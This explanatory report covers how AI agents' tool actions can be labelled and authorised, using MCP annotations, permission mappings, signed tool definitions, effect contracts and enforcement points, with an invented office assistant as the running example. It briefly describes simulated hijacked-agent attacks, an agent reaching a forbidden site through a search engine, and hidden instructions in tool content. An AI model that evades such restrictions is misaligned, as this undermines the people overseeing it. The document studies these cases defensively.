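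Sharma and Grossman tested the system with two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's calendar, the agent couldn't read July's or add an event on 29 June, and it couldn't book a flight or see the credit card until the user granted those permissions too. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and report no success rates. The demonstrations therefore show that the check works when the mapping is right, but not how often developers would get the mapping right. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings the system's most significant practical limitation.

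### Naming what a browser does

An agent with a browser may not need any of the connected apps' tools. If the office assistant could use a browser where the manager is signed in to the calendar, it could fill in the new-event form and click "Save" without calling `create_event`. Its list of tools would contain only operations such as clicking and typing, and a click at a given point on the screen may open an email or delete it.

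Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, look instead at HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's servers. A website's developers would publish an "agent sitemap" that names each relevant kind of request. On Amazon, a request to fetch the cart page becomes `ViewCart`, and one that submits an order becomes `PlaceOrder`. The entry for `PlaceOrder` also records where the total appears on the checkout page. A browser extension can then apply a rule such as "orders up to 50 dollars", whichever series of clicks led to the request.

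Someone has to write the sitemap. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab, a service for software projects, by going through the routes in its open-source code. Their sitemap covers 51 operations, while GitLab documents about 190 in its API. They believe software could generate sitemaps for sites built with common web frameworks, but they haven't built such a generator.

Each site has a prepared set of rules. A language model selects the ones a task needs, and the user then confirms them. In a test with 209 tasks, each of three models selected exactly the right rules for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in values such as a spending limit was harder. On 32 shopping tasks, the models got both the rules and the values right in 81–97% of cases. One model mistook a wishlist for a shopping cart, so it selected a rule about adding to the cart.

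To test security, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, for example by deleting projects or creating access tokens. The active rules allowed only reading and writing issues, which are entries in a project's discussion list, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. Each attack needed an operation that the rules didn't allow, so the test didn't cover an agent that posts confidential text in a permitted comment. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300.

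The extension doesn't interpret WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates, often with their own data formats. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection that existed before. Sharma and Grossman's system has a similar gap in browsers. It hides the parts of a page that the agent isn't permitted to use, but any part missing from its mapping stays visible. They could write a mapping for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign by Microsoft could easily break it.

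### How the list goes out of date

Under an earlier version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one when its list of tools changes. Because this is a recommendation rather than a requirement, a client can't treat the absence of a notice as proof that nothing has changed. Since July 2026, MCP no longer lets the list vary from one connection to another, which makes it easier to compare today's list with yesterday's. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) also lets clients keep a copy of the list for as long as the server allows. A new or withdrawn tool may therefore take that long to show up.

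*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signed and versioned tool definitions. The publisher lists a tool's name, description, inputs, version and required permissions, and signs the whole definition with a secret key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key and asks the user to approve the tool. It then stores the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the definition changes. The user must approve the tool again if the version changes, or if the definition changes under the same version number. The client records the second case as tampering. The definition can also include a hash of the formal description of the API behind the tool, so the client can detect changes to that description too.

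This would stop a stranger from passing off a tool as the calendar company's, and it would catch an unannounced edit to a description. It is less certain to catch a dishonest publisher. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose publisher later changes the code on the server so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. They require a new version whenever a tool's functions change, but they rely on the publisher to issue it. If the publisher leaves the definition and the API description alone, the fingerprint stays the same. A valid signature proves who made a statement about a tool, but not that the statement is true.

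Many changes to the invented company's list wouldn't involve a publisher. The sales team can add another automatic email, or someone can invite a supplier into the staff chat channel. Either change turns a "no" in the table's last column into a "yes" without changing any tool definition. The company could ask the people who manage workflows and automatic messages to report changes, and could compare the stored workflows with its list every night.

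The list can also become incomplete during a single task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with permitted calls that return a new resource, or introduce a new party, for which no permissions exist yet. For example, a search of the shared drive might return a link to a partner company's folder. The search was on the list, but nobody has decided what the assistant may do in that folder.

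### Tools whose actions can't all be listed

A list of an agent's actions can fully cover a tool that takes a ticket number and a reply, at least for a time, but not a tool that runs any script. To predict whether a script will send a message, a checker would sometimes have to predict whether another program will ever finish, because the script may run that program first and send the message only afterwards. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can predict this for every program. A checker can still recognise many harmless scripts, but it has to treat some of the others as possibly sending something.

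Web requests raise a different difficulty because the effect of a request depends on the server that receives it, and the server's owner can change how it responds at any time. An agent with a browser can also reach the same page in many ways. When Meng and colleagues forbade an agent to go directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. The actions available through the `run_workflow` tool are easier to list because the number of stored workflows is finite on any given day, though anyone with access to the automation service can add another.

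An organisation can replace a general tool with narrower ones. If the assistant needs only two workflows, the company can give it one tool to start each. Where the agent needs the general tool, a check on the requests it sends will cover more than a list of its possible uses. Any action still not on the list should require approval or be prohibited, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The last line of the table applies this principle to new workflows. The company can reduce the extra prompts by listing more workflows, starting with the ones people use most.

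## What should the label on an action say?

The invented company now has a list of its assistant's actions, with a column showing whether each one can reach an outsider. Software can't use that column until someone turns it into labels. A label is a machine-readable statement of what an action changes or discloses, and a rule can refer to it instead of to tool names. But the label has to include the distinction the rule depends on. For example, a rule about outsiders can't rely on a label that records only whether a tool changes something.

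MCP has a small standard set of labels. Yan sorts tools by their consequences, and Zhou and Zhang propose a fuller description of each tool's effects.

### The four hints in MCP

Since March 2025, the publisher of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool has been able to attach annotations to the tool's entry in the tool list. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour, each with a yes-or-no value and a default that applies if the publisher leaves it out. The table combines MCP's definitions with the client decisions that an MCP blog post suggested in March 2026.

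| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | true | show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | retry after a failure |
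| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with an "open world" of outside entities | true | check the output for untrusted content |

The hints about destruction and repetition apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The four hints can therefore distinguish ten kinds of tool, two that only read and eight that change something.

By default, a tool without annotations counts as dangerous in every respect, but the blog post notes that many servers have no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Each default is the cautious value, so a publisher who departs from one is always claiming that the tool is safer than a client would otherwise assume. Annotations, including false ones, can therefore only make a client that follows the defaults less careful.

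### None of the hints describes sending

The company's rule needs a label that shows when an action sends something to a person. `send_email` isn't read-only, and it isn't destructive because it adds a message without deleting anything. It isn't idempotent, since a second call sends a second message, and it is open because it reaches the outside world. A tool that uploads a new backup to an outside storage service has the same four values, even though nobody receives a message.

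`destructiveHint` is misleading for this rule. The blog post advises publishers to set it to false for operations that only add something. A publisher who follows that advice will mark `send_email` as not destructive, although nobody can take back a delivered email. A client that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then email Dana without asking, but would ask before correcting a phone number in the customer database.

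The company's closest option is to require approval for every tool marked as open-world and not read-only. This rule covers the invitation to Dana, but it also covers a meeting without guests, because the annotation applies to the tool and stays the same for every call. Whether the rule covers `update_record` depends on how the database's publisher interprets "open world".

### What counts as an open world

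The MCP definition gives a web search tool as an example of a tool with an open world, and a tool for the agent's own memory as an example of one without. A customer database falls somewhere between them, and publishers differ on which tools they count as open-world.

Outreach, which sells software for sales teams, marks all its MCP tools as open because they reach its own backend. Its help page, *Tool Annotations*, explains that the hint covers any system beyond the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# programmers uses a narrower definition, in which a tool is open if it can deal with an "unpredictable or dynamic set of entities" and closed if its domain is well defined. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, contrasts outside services and the internet with local or internal data.

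Under Outreach's reading, `update_record` would be open. Under the C# reading, it could be closed, since a customer database holds a known set of entries. Under Nuxt's, the label depends on whether customer data on another company's servers counts as internal. Two honest publishers could therefore label the action differently, and under the company's approximate rule, the automatic email about a delayed order would need approval with one label and go out without a prompt with the other.

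Outreach's choice makes sense for the decision the hint was meant to inform, because text from customers may contain hidden instructions and the blog post recommends treating anything external as possibly untrusted. But a client can't use the hint to tell a server's tools apart if they all have the same value. Outreach also describes `destructiveHint` as covering tools that may modify or destroy data, while the MCP definition contrasts destructive changes with additions.

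### Can a label help if nobody can trust it?

Even a label with an agreed meaning may be false. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the annotations were first under review. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, which is only a display name.

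The Model Context Protocol post describes the result as a compromise. Every annotation is a hint, clients must distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification still requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers.

The compromise largely adopts Hosmer's position on untrusted servers, but it leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the blog post, most clients trust every server that someone installs. If the invented company's client works that way, it accepts the annotations of all five connected apps as soon as someone links them.

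The blog post also includes a tentative set of questions for judging new annotations. One is how a client would behave differently after reading them. It comes from Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, who couldn't see how the annotations in one proposal would change a client's behavior. Another is whether the label is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some publishers get it wrong, but a contract has to be true because something depends on it. A contract therefore belongs in the authorization system, the connection or the running software, where a control can enforce it.

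By this test, the company's rule needs a contract. If the calendar's publisher leaves invitations out of the label, Dana gets one that nobody approved. Even `readOnlyHint` doesn't clearly qualify as a hint. It is most commonly used to skip a confirmation, which the blog post acknowledges makes sense only if the client trusts the label.

The test probably works better on the uses of a label than on the label itself. Suppose a client asks for approval only when a tool has a "sends messages" label. A false label causes an unnecessary prompt, and a missing one leaves the user no worse off than before the label existed. But if the client asks by default and skips the prompt for tools labeled "sends nothing", a false label lets a tool send a message without approval. So the company can accept labels from anyone if they only add prompts, but it needs a good reason to believe a label that removes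 one.

The company could also define its own label. MCP tools have a `_meta` field for private additions, so a server that the company runs could include an entry such as `com.example/reaches-outsiders`. Ordinary clients wouldn't recognise the entry, so the company would also need a client or gateway that does.

### Proposals to extend the hints

The March blog post listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. By late November 2026, none of them had become part of the standard or appeared in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals.

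| Proposal | Status in March 2026 | In the interest group's charter |
|---|---|---|
| #1913, trust and sensitivity annotations | draft | draft |
| #1984, comprehensive tool annotations | draft | draft |
| #1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | proposal | not listed |
| #1560, `secretHint` | proposal | not listed |
| #1487, `trustedHint` | proposal | not listed |

Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, sets up a group to consider the proposals together. Its list isn't exhaustive, so the three missing proposals may still be under consideration. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. According to MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal enters the formal process only when a working group or the project's core maintainers agree to sponsor it. A late November copy of the charter still has the same open questions, including whether MCP needs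 more annotations. A company that wants a rule about outsiders now shouldn't wait for these proposals.

The trust and sensitivity proposal, #1913, by Sam Morrow at GitHub and Robert Reichel at OpenAI, responds to gaps the two companies found when they ran MCP in their products. It would label the results of calls as well as tools. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no warning would stay on once any result had set it, and the record of where data came from would keep growing. If the assistant read a confidential price list in the morning, its session would still count as confidential when it wrote to Dana later.

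Contributors have begun writing trial code for this proposal. One submission, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, was still open. It has fields for data sensitivity, the destinations of inputs and outputs, outcome severity and data source. The destination field comes closest to what the invented company needs, if its values distinguish outsiders from staff.

The post that summarises #1913 also suggests two simpler additions. `egressHint` would mark a tool that can move data outside the system's boundary, for example by sending email, uploading a file or publishing. It would separate two risks that `openWorldHint` now combines, reading untrusted material and sending data out. Publishers would still have to agree on where the boundary is. If it includes only the company's own computers, even adding a meeting without guests sends data outside it, because another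 company hosts the calendar. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, and could also mark sending an email as irreversible.

The charter also lists draft #1862, which would add a check before each call. The client would send the server the inputs it plans to use, and the server would return the annotations for that call. The calendar could then return one label for a meeting with Dana and another for an hour the manager blocks out for herself. A dishonest server could still return a false label. The client would also have to reveal the inputs, including Dana's address, before anyone had approved the call.

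### Labelling by consequence

Yan starts from what people want to control, such as spending or deletion, and groups tools from different services by those consequences. The labels have three dimensions:

- Action type records what a tool can do. The choices are to read or search, create, modify or manage, delete, send, spend, execute, control something physical, handle credentials or identity, or do something else. A tool can have several of these labels.
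- Data sensitivity records whether the tool handles health, credential or identity, financial, location or personal-communication data.
- Externality records whether the action affects only the user's own environment, or also other people, money or the physical world.

Yan keeps the type of action separate from the sensitivity of the data because a harmless action can involve sensitive information. Reading a bank record changes nothing, so a rule about changes wouldn't cover it, even though the data is financial. MCP's four hints can't express how sensitive the data is, since a tool that reads bank records and one that reads the weather could have the same four values.

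For people who aren't software specialists, Yan reduces the dimensions to four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. If several rules apply to one tool, the assistant follows the strictest. For example, `create_event` creates something and sends something. If the company allows the assistant to create things but wants it to ask before sending, the assistant has to ask before using `create_event`.

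The designer of a short list of categories must also decide what happens to actions that fit none of them. Yan built a working program that applies such rules to MCP calls and asks the user when no rule exists. In Yan's study of how people use the four categories, however, 5 of the 18 simulated actions belonged to none of them and ran automatically. Running such actions automatically is convenient when they are harmless, but it would let the office assistant's `update_record` run without a prompt if nobody had noticed that the tool can send an email.

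Yan's program labels a tool when first discovering it, without checking the inputs of individual calls. `create_event` is therefore labeled "send" even when the guest list is empty. The externality label also doesn't distinguish Dana from a colleague, because both are other people. With these labels, the company can write the rule "ask before anything goes to another person", but it can't limit the rule to outsiders.

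### Effect contracts

The effect contracts that Zhou and Zhang propose can make that distinction because they include the recipients. A contract would list the resources a tool's operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and the changes it may make in outside systems. Before each call, an enforcement point would compare these possible effects with the policy the user approved. Zhou and Zhang offer this as a design direction and haven't built or tested it.

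A contract for `create_event` might look like this:

- Resources: the manager's calendar.
- Data sent: the meeting's title, time and description.
- Recipients: every address in the guest list.
- Changes: a new meeting in the calendar.

The third entry refers to an input, so its content changes with each call. The company's rule then becomes a short formula:

**ask if R(c) ⊄ S**

Here c is the proposed call, R(c) is the set of people who might receive something according to the contract, and S is the set of staff. The symbol ⊄ means that at least one member of the left set is missing from the right set. If the manager invites Dana and a colleague, R(c) contains Dana, who isn't in S, so the assistant asks. If she blocks out an hour for herself, R(c) is empty and the assistant goes ahead. Where a contract can't determine the recipients, R(c) has to include everyone who might receive something,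 like Zhou and Zhang's mapping α.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a contract may block permitted work if it lists effects the tool can't have, and may let an unauthorized action through if it leaves out a real effect. The omission is harder to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults suggests.

### The six tools in three vocabularies

The table labels all six tools of the office assistant. The MCP column shows only values that differ from the defaults, so "none" means the tool counts as changing things, destructive, unsafe to repeat and open. The consequence column gives each tool's action types, the most sensitive data it is likely to handle, and whether it affects others. Some labels are judgement calls, and another person might classify the data differently.

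| Tool | MCP hints | Consequence labels | Contract: resources and changes | Contract: data sent and recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | `destructiveHint: false` | send; personal communication; affects others | manager's mailbox; adds a sent message | text and attachments, to every address, including those in copy |
| `create_event` | `destructiveHint: false` | create, send; personal communication; affects others | manager's calendar; adds a meeting | title, time and description, to every guest |
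| `share_file` | `destructiveHint: false` | modify, send; any kind of data; affects others | the chosen file or folder; adds access for a person | the contents, including later additions to a folder, to that person |
| `reply_to_ticket` | `destructiveHint: false` | send; personal communication; affects others | the ticket; adds a reply | the reply, to whoever opened the ticket |
| `update_record` | none | modify, send; identity; affects others | the customer's entry; changes a field | a notice to the customer if the order becomes "delayed"; otherwise nothing |
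| `run_workflow` | none | execute, send; financial; affects others | depends on the workflow; may use a colleague's mailbox or a chat account | the price list, to every address in the spreadsheet; sales totals, to the chat channel; for a new workflow, anything to anyone |

The first four tools in the MCP column have the same label, which makes them look safer than a tool with no label. A rule for tools that are open and not read-only would cover all six tools as labelled here. It would miss `update_record` if the publisher marked the database as closed, and it would trigger a confirmation request for every other change in an open service, even if nobody received anything.

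All six tools have the label "send" in the consequence column, so one rule covers them all. The company has to supply some of these labels itself. Yan's program reads only a tool's name, description and inputs, so somebody must add "send" to `update_record` from the company's own list of actions. The rule will also cause prompts about messages to colleagues.

Only the contract lets the company apply its rule as written, to all six tools and only for outsiders. It also takes the most work, because the enforcement point has to look up who opened a ticket and who is in the chat channel, and somebody has to rewrite the contract when the sales team adds another automatic message. A company with few internal messages might reasonably use the consequence labels instead and accept the extra prompts.

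### A short vocabulary or a rich one

The main argument for a short vocabulary is that publishers have to fill it in. MCP's annotations are optional so that publishers can start easily, and many publishers supply none even though there are only four hints. A vocabulary with twenty fields would probably have more left blank. It would also give publishers more terms to disagree about, as they already do about "open world". Hefner's objection applies here too, because filling in a field that no client uses is work without a benefit.

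Users will also write only so many rules. Yan offered four categories so that each participant had to set only four rules. The ten action types alone allow 1,023 combinations, which is more than anyone would want to write rules for.

MCP's vocabulary is too small to express an ordinary office rule, however carefully publishers label their actions. The blog post reports that companies using MCP want more annotations than exist, while developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes. Demand for new labels therefore comes mainly from organisations like the invented company, which have rules about customers, money and confidential data.

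The two sides conflict less if the stored label can differ from the choices that users see. A client can show the manager four categories while the enforcement point uses a more detailed record. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes a product that works partly this way. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, now records the effects of each action in a field of its own and derives the standard MCP hints from that field. Clients that support only the standard can still read the hints.

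When a specific fact about an action implies a more general one, the label should record the specific fact, even if no client uses it yet. Software can infer from "sends an invitation to every guest" that a tool isn't read-only, but it can't infer from "not read-only" that Dana will receive an email. If the invented company can maintain only one field beyond the standard hints, that field should probably list the recipients, since the company's rule depends on them and the hints leave them out.

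## Who writes the labels, and how often are they wrong?

The invented company could get labels for its assistant's tools from each tool's publisher, the platform whose directory lists the connected app, the company's own administrator, or a language model that reads the tools' descriptions. These sources have different information about a tool and different stakes in its label.

| Author | What the author can find out | What the author is likely to miss | Interest in the label |
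|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | the code and the service's standard behaviour | how each customer has set the service up | fewer prompts for users; a place in the directory |
| Platform | the description, and the results of its own tests | the code; customers' settings | a safe directory, but also a large one |
| Administrator | the company's settings, workflows and staff list | the code of outside services | no wrong messages, but few complaints about prompts |
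| Language model | the tool's name, description and inputs | anything that these leave out | none, but misleading text can deceive it |

For example, the customer database's publisher doesn't know about the sales team's automatic email for delayed orders, but the administrator can look it up.

Publishers also have a reason to prefer the safer-looking label. Anthropic says Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time but always asks before running destructive ones. Fewer prompts make an app more pleasant to use, so a publisher may choose "read-only" when the correct label is debatable. This conflict of interest is weaker when a company runs its own MCP server. According to Model Context Protocol, labels from such a server are good enough to base a policy on, while those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best".

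### What the app directories require

Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of connected apps, and both reject apps whose labels are missing. In a policy dated 15 April, Anthropic (2026) requires publishers to supply all applicable MCP annotations and to write descriptions that "precisely match actual functionality". Each tool needs a title and a hint, either `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Anthropic also rejects tools that mix reading and writing, such as a general tool for making any web request. Publishers have to split these into separate tools, which helps with labelling because an annotation covers a whole tool.

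OpenAI requires publishers to use `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to mark tools that create, update, delete, post or send, and `openWorldHint` to mark tools that publish something or deal with outside systems or accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI also asked for a detailed justification of each hint. According to an error message a developer posted in a forum thread, *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), the submission form requires every tool to have a true or false value for all three hints.

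OpenAI's wording mentions sending, so it suits the invented company better. Anthropic's criteria mention modifying and deleting, and `send_email` arguably does neither. Anthropic relies less on labels for payments because its directory excludes apps that transfer money unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in writing.

Software can find missing labels more easily than false ones. Anthropic's submission portal flags tools without a title or hint, and an April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. By default, Anthropic lists an app after automatically scanning the submission for compliance with its policy. The publisher must confirm that it has run every tool, but Anthropic's reviewers test each tool only in apps that Anthropic selects for its "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that even this verification "isn't a security audit".

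OpenAI's reviewers connect to an app's server, using test credentials if it needs them, and sometimes question the annotations the publisher supplied. A developer's post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection in which OpenAI wrote that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, another developer complains after a fourth rejection that OpenAI hadn't identified the wrong annotation, and that each answer took one to two weeks. A publisher who has to guess which annotation is wrong might keep changing them until the app passes, whether or not they end up correct. Two developers' accounts can't show how many false annotations the reviewers catch.

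### How many published tools carry labels

Many apps are outside both directories. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list of every hosted server in the official MCP registry, a public index of servers. They received lists of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, and 74.0% of the tools had at least one of the four hints. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all with every hint filled in. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

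Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Publishers annotated either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none (122). In a hand-picked group that included well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so a company that judges by famous apps will overestimate how many tools are annotated in the rest. The lowest share of annotated tools, 325 of 1,856, comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026).

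| Count | Tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, hosted servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, locally installed servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

A tool can have a label that gives no useful information. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, 65.8% of tools had a `destructiveHint`, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

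### How many of the labels are correct

None of these counts tests whether a hint is true, because the researchers only read what the servers declared. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When Neither Side Confirms* by comparing labels with source code. They took 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used a program to flag tools that might be destructive, which they define to include sending messages, moving money and running commands. Two language models from different companies then reviewed the code of 366 flagged tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classified 269 as destructive.

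After correcting for tools the program missed, they estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%. False labels can cause harm even in a client that follows MCP's cautious defaults, where missing labels are harmless.

Yao and colleagues estimate that harm by pairing the 269 tools with 41 open-source clients and assuming that every client asks for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairs, a destructive tool would still run without approval because its publisher had labelled it safe and its server didn't ask either. Including the missed tools raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

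The 5.4% figure only approximates an error rate. Some of these labels may be correct in MCP's sense, as `destructiveHint: false` is for `send_email`, but the invented company's agent would still send an email without approval. The calculation also includes destructive tools with no label, so the share of safe labels among labelled destructive tools must be higher than 5.4%.

Missing labels can also cause unnecessary requests for approval. Under the same assumption, clients would ask before running the tool in 82.4% of the pairs where it had looked destructive but wasn't, compared with 19.9% under their current settings.

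### A language model as the author

If publishers supply no labels, or none that a company trusts, the company can have a language model write them. Yan tested this in August 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 5 assign the consequence labels.

Yan selected 120 tools from the collection of 538 on 36 servers, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled all 120. Their agreement on action type was α = .88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on data sensitivity and externality was .89 on a similar measure. So the labels are clear enough for people to apply consistently, even to difficult tools.

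Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100 without changing the instructions further. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools. It chose the same main action for 90.0%, ignoring missing or extra secondary labels. It matched the people on data sensitivity for 77.8% and on externality for 86.9%.

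The 90% figure overstates how accurate the labels are for a rule about sending. If people label `create_event` as both "create" and "send" but the model labels it only "create", the model's answer still counts as correct on the main action, but a rule against sending won't stop the invitation to Dana.

Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools.

| Method | How it chooses action labels | Exact agreement | Main action |
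|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | interprets the name, description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords | looks for words such as verbs in the name and description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | assigns "read", "write" or "admin", then lists the actions that level covers | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Most similar tool | copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

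The model's 72.5% includes the 20 tools used to improve its instructions, so 69.0% is the fairer estimate. The scope method probably does badly on exact agreement because a level such as "write" covers several actions.

The model also labeled some tools inconsistently. Yan had it label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. It gave five of the difficult tools different action labels in different runs, but gave each clear tool the same labels every time. The program stores each tool's labels for later use, so how a difficult tool is treated may depend on the answer the model happened to give first.

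### What the errors do to a "never" rule

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. When the program instead sent doubtful cases to the user, 11% got through without review, and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

Suppose the invented company links more apps until its assistant has 200 tools, 40 of which can send something. It sets "never" for sending. If Yan's average rates held for this rule, the results would be:

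| | Of 40 sending tools, get through | Of 160 other tools, stopped or queried |
|---|---|---|
| Labels applied directly | 0.14 × 40 = 5.6 | 0.04 × 160 = 6.4 |
| Doubtful cases go to the user | 0.11 × 40 = 4.4 | 0.07 × 160 = 11.2 |

Asking the user catches about one more sending tool and causes about five more needless interruptions. It helps so little because the model's confidence is rarely low when its label is wrong. Only 3 of Yan's 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggers a question to the user.

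The test set was deliberately hard, so a company with ordinary tools could expect fewer than five or six misses. But the program reuses the stored label, so it would repeat each miss at every call to that tool. The damage also depends on which tool it misses. If it misses `run_workflow`, one call could send a price list to every address in the spreadsheet.

The administrator could check the model's work, starting with the tools it hasn't labelled "send", because a rule about sending can miss a tool only if it lacks that label. In this example, the model would label about 41 tools "send", 34 of them correctly. The administrator would have to look through the other 159 to find the six it missed, which is tedious but feasible. They could begin with tools that change something in an app known to send notifications. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on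 its own.

### What reading the code or running the tool adds

The people in Yan's test read the same text as the model and didn't run the tools or look at their code. If a description doesn't mention that a tool automatically sends an email, the people and the model may agree on a wrong label. Yan also didn't test descriptions that were deliberately misleading or contained hidden instructions to the model. The collection had more tools for developers and databases than many consumer products would, so the rates may differ for an office assistant.

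Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions and code disagree. They count a tool as inconsistent under this condition:

**F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(claimed)**

A tool's description is wrong if the tool does more, less or something other than the description promises, or if it has at least one effect on its surroundings that the description leaves out. For example, a tool described as a weather query might also save the city in the user's history and report the query to an analytics service.

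Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them. Because models tend to agree with the way a question is worded, they asked it once whether each description and its code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, and used a further prompt when the answers conflicted. The model judged 9.93% of the descriptions inconsistent. The most common fault was overstating what the code does, which wastes a call but doesn't conceal an effect. The share of descriptions that would cause a rule about sending to be misapplied is therefore probably well below 10%.

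Code doesn't settle every label either. When two people checked a sample of the labels in the study by Yao and colleagues, they agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the people considered the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, but the models had labeled it destructive. These errors add prompts but don't let destructive actions through. The simpler program that had flagged the tools, partly by looking for verbs such as "delete" and "send", did much worse. In 40 repositories where the researchers had models list every tool, it flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools.

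Running a tool can reveal behaviour that reading its code misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on deliberately vulnerable servers, including seven written in JavaScript. A program that read the servers' code detected none of the seven, but running them in a sandbox exposed them all. One could execute any code a caller sent it, and its risk score rose from 0 to 65.3 out of 100 after the sandbox run. The difference may partly reflect how poorly the code-reading program handles JavaScript.

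The invented company can't read the code of its outside services, so it has to rely on trials with its test customer. One trial with a "delayed" order can show that `update_record` sends messages, but no number of trials with other values can show that it never does. The administrator should therefore add the "send" label if a trial sends a message, but check the database's notification settings before removing the label.

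## Where is a rule checked, and what do current products let people restrict?

The invented company can now label its assistant's actions, by hand or with some help from a language model. For a label to stop an action, software has to compare the label with the company's rule each time the assistant proposes a call, at a point that the call passes through.

### From labels to a decision

An enforcement point can handle each proposed call in six steps.

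1. Read the whole call, including the tool, the linked account and the inputs.
2. Look up the action's labels. If a label depends on the inputs, as the recipients of an invitation do, work it out for this call.
3. Collect every rule that refers to one of these labels.
4. Follow the strictest of them. "Never" is stricter than "ask", and "ask" is stricter than "allow".
5. If a label is missing or doubtful, or if no rule matches, ask a person. If nobody is there to answer, refuse.
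6. Pass on exactly the call that the check covered. If an input changes afterwards, start again.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one formula:

**D(c) = the strictest member of { d(r) : r ∈ M(c) } ∪ U(c)**

Here c is the call, M(c) is the set of rules that match it, and d(r) is the outcome rule r sets. U(c) contains "ask" if a label is missing or doubtful or if M(c) is empty, and is empty otherwise. A missing label can therefore change "allow" to "ask", but it can't change "never" to something less strict.

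Yan's program follows most of this procedure. It sits between the agent and an MCP server, and it forwards each call, holds it for the user or blocks it. If the labelling model returns no answer or an invalid one, the program prompts the user. It skips the second half of step 2 because it doesn't read the inputs of individual calls. It also handles only one server at a time, so it couldn't yet serve an assistant with five connected apps.

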